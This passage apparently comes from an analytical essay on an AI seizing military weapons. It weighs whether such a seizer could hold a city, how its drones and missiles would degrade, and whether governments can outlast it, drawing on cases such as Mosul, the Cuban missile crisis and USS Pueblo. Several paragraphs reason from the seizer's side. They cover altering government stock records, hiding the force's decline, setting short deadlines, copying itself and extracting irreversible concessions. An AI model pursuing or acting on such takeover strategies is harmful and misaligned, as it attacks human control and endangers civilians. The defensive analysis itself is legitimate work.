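Japan and Iraq had similar ratios but very different results. In Japan, the emperor had told his people to accept defeat, and ministries and police kept working under American direction. In Iraq, the occupiers dissolved the army and faced a large insurgency. The rule of thumb predicts outcomes poorly on its own because a cooperative local government can do much of the work that troops would otherwise have to do.

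Nobody knows how many soldiers one armed drone can replace in this kind of work. A drone can watch several streets at once and kill someone in them, but it can't search a flat, question a witness or staff a checkpoint. Even if each drone did the work of ten soldiers, a city of one million would need 2,000 working drones, and the US Air Force has only a few hundred large armed ones. If a seizer began with 4,000 suitable drones and they became unusable as quickly as the Afghan Black Hawks did, fewer than 2,000 would still work after a month.

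A smaller force can capture a city if the defenders run. In June 2014, perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took Mosul, a city of well over a million people, in about six days because Iraqi units that heavily outnumbered them abandoned their posts. The group then held the city for three years by bringing in thousands more fighters, many of them local, and making the existing city employees work for it. An AI could perhaps capture a city that quickly with machines alone, but it would need the city's employees to hold it for three years.

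### Can the defenders wait?

If seized weapons lose their value over time, a government can try to outlast them. To do that, it must be able to estimate how long they will stay usable, endure the harm they do in the meantime and cut off new supplies.

A government knows more about its own weapons than about a foreign enemy's because it bought them and recorded where it sent them. But an AI that had gained access to those records could have changed them, and the government would then have to check them against paper receipts and storekeepers' memories. Mistakes about stocks can be dangerous. In October 1962, American leaders considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had around 100 short-range nuclear weapons.

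Whether the government should wait or attack depends on which input the seizer runs out of first. Suppose a seizer has 20 drones and 40 missiles and destroys one target a week. If the government expects to lose ten targets in an assault on the base, waiting is better only if the drones fail within ten weeks. If a ground crew is working and half the remaining drones fail each month, about four would still be flying after ten weeks. The last would fail after about 19 weeks, and the seizer would have destroyed 19 targets by then, so the government should attack. If the ground crew has left, each drone can fly only once. The 20 drones could destroy 20 targets if they were all armed and fuelled at the start, but only one or two if the rest were unarmed and unfuelled. The government therefore needs to know how many drones are ready to fly, as well as how many missiles are in store, before it decides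 whether to wait.

Some harms are too great for a government to wait for the seizer to run out of weapons. If the seizer held nuclear missiles, for example, a government could not accept one launch a week until they were gone. It might still wait if it thought an assault would trigger a launch, but it would then be hoping that the seizer chose not to fire, rather than waiting for the missiles to run out.

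To cut off supplies, the government must control the roads, power lines and networks around the seized force and know who is still helping it. Waiting for the weapons to fail is a mistake if the seizer is using the time to build robots or copy itself, since the weapons then only have to last until their replacements are ready. The defenders also can't start waiting out the seizer until they know about the seizure.

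### Threats that fade

A seizer that only threatens to attack uses almost no munitions, but its threat weakens if the other side can see the force deteriorating. Analysts can count the aircraft leaving a runway in satellite images, and people nearby can hear engines fail to start. If 20 drones flew on Monday and 12 on Thursday, the threatened government would have good reason to ask for another week to respond, because the force might shrink further in that time.

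A large force can stay frightening even in poor condition. If each of *n* weapons has a probability *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 20 drones that each have only a 10 per cent chance of working, *P*, the chance that at least one works, is still 88 per cent. With three such drones, it is 27 per cent. A threat to destroy one building therefore stays credible for longer than a threat to destroy a hundred. Missiles in sealed containers are better suited to threats than aircraft, because the containers look the same from outside whether or not the missiles work.

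A seizer could try to hide the decline by keeping its aircraft on the ground. Iraqi pilots similarly could not tell how many of Iran's F-14s still worked. But if the seizer flies no aircraft for weeks, the government may suspect that they no longer work. The seizer could prove otherwise with an attack, but that would use up weapons and might make the government unwilling to negotiate. The seizer therefore has a reason to make its demands early, while its force is visibly strong, and to set short deadlines.

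Even a successful threat may gain little if the victim can take back what it gave. In 1968, North Korea captured the American spy ship USS Pueblo and demanded a signed admission of spying in return for the crew. After 11 months, an American general read out a statement that the admission was false, then signed it. North Korea released the crew but kept the ship. A government that passed a law or recognised a new ruler under threat could likewise reverse its decision once the seized weapons stopped working. A seizer whose weapons would work for only a few weeks would gain more by demanding something the victim could not take back, such as a copy of secret data.
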